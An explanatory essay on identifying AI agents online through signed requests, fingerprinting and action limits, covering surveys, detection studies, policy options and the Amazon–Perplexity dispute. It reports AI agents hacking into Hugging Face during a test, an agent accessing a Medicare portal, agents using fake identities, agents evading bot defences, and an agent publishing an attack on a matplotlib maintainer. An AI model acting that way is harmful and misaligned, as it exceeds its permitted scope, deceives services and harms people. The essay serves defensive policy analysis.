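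A survey for Strata, which sells identity software, found that 44% of organisations authenticate agents with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts. (These add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several.) The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the survey, reports that only 21% keep a real-time register of their agents.

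None of these figures is a count of signing keys. A company can treat an agent as a separate identity and still give it only a password. On the other hand, a seller that issued a shared API key to Marlow can tell from that key whom to bill.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its requests. Six explicitly imitate ordinary Chrome traffic. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The researchers did not test how the agents behave.

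That count is somewhat out of date. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and that Google started signing for its bots and crawlers in June. Amazon has added signing to a browser tool for agent developers. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* still describes the technique as niche on the open web. But the share of requests could be well above one in 30, since a few large companies may send much of the traffic.

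Figures for overall bot traffic are a poor measure of shopping agents, such as one buying chairs, because these agents are a small and different part of that traffic. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that automated traffic accounts for nearly 58% of webpage requests, according to Cloudflare. This includes search engines and programs that collect text for training models. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026.

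### Four incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

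OpenAI signs requests from one product, ChatGPT Agent, but not everything its models send. Nobody intended the agents in the test to attack a real company, so there was little reason to give them keys for identifying themselves to one. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its test machines, the signatures would have identified OpenAI, and Hugging Face could have called the company as soon as it noticed the intrusion. That might have saved the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding. However, agents that get around a test's other restrictions might also get around the program that signs their traffic. OpenAI's own records of its agents' actions seem more useful here, because OpenAI could have checked them without waiting for a victim to complain.

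The delay was much longer in the second case. An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The agent would have left a signature only if its operator had set it up to sign when visiting such sites. The signature would have named the right party if the key had belonged to the operator rather than to the holder of the account the agent was using.

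If the portal's staff noticed something odd in June and could not tell who was responsible, a signature could have prevented most of the 84-day delay. If they noticed nothing, the signature would have stayed unread in a log. If the operator knew before September and did not report it, the government needed a rule requiring prompt notification rather than a signature, because the operator already knew whose agent it was.

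The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported agents using fake identities. An agent that types a false name into a form usually leaves no signature. If its operator's network automatically signed every request with a key the agent could not reach, a form in the name of "Anna Smith" would arrive with the operator's signature, and the service could ask why the two did not match. They may differ for good reasons, since an assistant often fills in forms for customers. This would work against an agent that deceives people without its operator's knowledge, but not if the operator took part in the deception and had bought a certificate in a false name, or if the agent had obtained another company's key. In those cases the signature would point investigators to the wrong party and probably lengthen the delay.

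The fourth incident, which involved no break-in, began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him. The person running the agent stayed anonymous. The agent would have signed its work only if the site hosting the code or the site hosting the article had required it. Even then, unless someone had checked the identity of the key's owner, the signatures would have shown only that the same agent wrote the code and the article, which was already fairly clear.

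A certificate in the operator's real name would have helped Shambaugh a great deal, because he could have asked a person to take the article down that day. Of the four cases, this is probably the best one for compulsory signing, since the agent was using ordinary websites that could have required a signature. But the requirement would also burden honest people, many of whom contribute to software or publish opinions under a pseudonym. Holding their real names in escrow would protect them, but Shambaugh would then have had to wait for the operator's name.

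### Recognising an agent that has not signed

A website that wants to refuse unsigned agents has to distinguish them from people, who don't sign their requests either. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) ran six AI agents against test websites protected by common defences, including puzzles meant to stop bots. Some of the agents got past every defence.

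The researchers had more success with browser fingerprinting, which compares details of a visitor's connection and browser with those of known software. (These fingerprints are unrelated to the cryptographic ones used in signatures.) The method distinguished all six agents from people and from each other. Agents that tried to hide often became easier to spot, presumably because their disguises were unusual.

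In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write in a forum on a test site. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students. Some, for example, pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

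These results come from agents the researchers had already studied, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Identification is also less reliable early in a visit. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identified six agents with 100% accuracy from complete visits, but after three requests its classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was just over 60%.

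Even a small error rate matters when most customers are people. Suppose a seller has 10,000 human customers and 100 unsigned agents, and its detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of the people. The seller would turn away 100 people along with the 100 agents. A fingerprint can show which agent product is visiting, but not which of the product's thousands of users sent the agent.

### Refusing or slowing unsigned agents

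Kang and colleagues cite a measurement that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked bots. Resistance to AI crawlers is growing, however. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes how Cloudflare began blocking them by default in July 2025. Publishers had good reason to want this, because in mid-2025 OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Google's search crawler fetched about 14. For a furniture seller, however, a visiting agent may buy something. A seller that refuses all unsigned agents loses those sales to a competitor that accepts them.

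Chan and colleagues preferred to slow agents without IDs rather than block them. Services could also reward identification, such as by letting agents with IDs skip puzzles. CHEQ reports a similar reward at Shopify, where signed requests qualify for higher rate limits.

Slowing unsigned visitors works best against operators who need to make many requests. Suppose a seller allows each unsigned visitor one request every 10 seconds. An agent making two requests per second would fall from 172,800 requests a day to 8,640, which would seriously hinder it if it were copying a price list. But it could get back to 172,800 by spreading its requests over 20 internet addresses, and Fayolle and colleagues found that bots change addresses easily. The limit would hardly affect an agent placing one fraudulent order for 4,800 euros, because that takes only a few requests.

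Chan and colleagues point out that encrypted web connections became normal without a central authority enforcing them, because browsers, search engines and others pushed for them. Signing could spread in the same way, but browsers could tell when a website lacked encryption, whereas a service often can't tell an unsigned agent from a person. The agent can then avoid whatever treatment the service gives to unsigned agents.

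### Amazon and Perplexity

Some operators have a reason not to declare their agents, as a dispute over Comet, a Perplexity browser that can shop for its users, illustrates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, on the grounds that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

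Amazon argues that a company whose software shops in another company's store should do so openly and accept the store's decision on whether to allow it. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant", so a customer who is allowed to log in to Amazon may send software to do it. Both companies have a commercial interest. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and customers who shop through Comet may see fewer of the ads Amazon sells.

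A signature would deal with Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but it would also make Comet easy to block. When signing is voluntary, if a large store uses signatures mainly to exclude rival agents, their operators will stop signing, and the store will know less about its visitors. A rule requiring agents to sign might therefore need a second rule limiting a dominant store's reasons for refusing them. The second rule would be hard to write, since a store also needs to be able to refuse an agent it considers insecure.

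### Whether signing should be compulsory

Governments could make signing compulsory, and some are taking an interest in agent identity. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* mentions Estonia's plan to assign digital identities to AI agents. It also cites a *South China Morning Post* report that China plans a "closed-loop system" with one identity framework for all agents. The Chinese plan is a seven-part national standard on how agents connect. Some of China's national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended, so operators cannot tell from the plan's form alone whether they would have to comply.

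A state could avoid careless private issuers by issuing every identity itself. But Marlow's sellers may be in several countries, and each country would have to decide whether to trust the other governments' checks. Much would also depend on whether the register had to include each agent's operator, since an agent can be given an identity without naming who answers for it.

The best argument for compulsion is that it makes an unsigned agent more suspicious, even if hostile operators ignore the rule. Suppose a seller receives visits from 1,000 honest agents and 10 hostile ones, and the hostile ones never sign:

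| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned honest agents | Unsigned hostile agents | Hostile share of unsigned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Refusing unsigned agents would turn away 80 honest agents for every hostile one when few agents sign, but only one when nearly all do. A law could get the whole market to that point, whereas a single seller that refused unsigned agents earlier would lose customers.

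However, the 10 or 50 honest agents left over are not a random selection. Otsuka and colleagues argue that systems which refuse by default filter operators by resources rather than trustworthiness. Large companies have staff to manage credentials, but someone running an open model on a home computer does not, and would probably need a certificate in their own name. A customer of a large platform could rely on the platform's key and remain unknown to the website. Refusing by default would therefore push people towards large platforms, even those who chose an open model to keep their data at home.

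Compulsory signing would also give more power to whoever decides which signatures count. Cloudflare is in a strong position because it handles traffic for a large share of websites. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* explains that the company manually approves the well-behaved services on its list of verified bots. Operators can also apply to join a separate list of signed agents, described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, the company presents identity as a way for publishers to decide whom they welcome. That is partly right, but many publishers will keep the default settings, which Cloudflare chooses. Free certificates, published criteria and a right of appeal would make a compulsory scheme less harmful to small operators. Exempting them would also help, although a hostile operator could then pretend to be small.

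Hostile operators could also get around the rule by making their agents look like people, or by signing with a bought or stolen key, as malware authors do. If websites admitted only signed agents, Marlow's key would be worth stealing just to get in, and more of the resulting complaints would go to Marlow.

Otsuka and colleagues suggest demanding strong credentials only at high-risk points. A seller might let anyone look up the price of a chair, but ask for a signature before delivering 40 chairs on credit. This seems better than a general requirement, since most of the burden falls on transactions where the seller has something to lose. The seller would still have to decide how to handle a large order that appears to come from a person.

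### Limiting the action, whoever sends it

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises preparing for agents that nobody can detect. Many will work inside the customer's browser or phone, so the service will see the usual login from the usual device. Loosemore would treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person pressed the buttons. For consequential actions, Loosemore recommends a spending cap, fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

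For an unsigned order of 40 chairs, this could work as follows:

1. The seller accepts orders of up to 300 euros from a new customer without further checks.
2. Because this order is for 4,800 euros, it sends the details to the phone number in the company register and asks for confirmation.
3. It sends a receipt to the customer's registered address.
4. It waits 24 hours before dispatch, and the customer can cancel free of charge during that time.

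The seller does not need to know whether an agent placed the order. The same steps would catch a hijacked agent with a valid signature, a thief with a stolen password and an employee who typed an extra zero. But they work only if the agent cannot complete them itself. If it controls the phone that receives the confirmation request, it may be able to press "yes", so the seller would do better to require a fingerprint or a call to a person.

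The steps also have to apply to everyone. Loosemore's scheme for agents that declare themselves includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but an agent using the customer's browser never reaches that check. If declared agents faced stricter limits than apparent humans, operators would have another reason not to declare them. The seller could avoid this by setting the same limits for all customers and relaxing them for agents with a good signed record. These limits would delay honest human customers, and a buyer who needs chairs tomorrow may go elsewhere.

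Limits on actions cannot handle every problem. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may have come from a real resident with the right to object, so neither a signature nor a confirmation request would have reduced the number. Nor can anyone undo an agent's reading of a medical record, so the useful limits for a service like the Medicare portal are on how much one session can open before somebody has to confirm it. The matplotlib agent reached its readers without going through a payment or delivery service. A website could have held its article until a person approved it, but it would have had to do the same for everyone else who wanted to publish.
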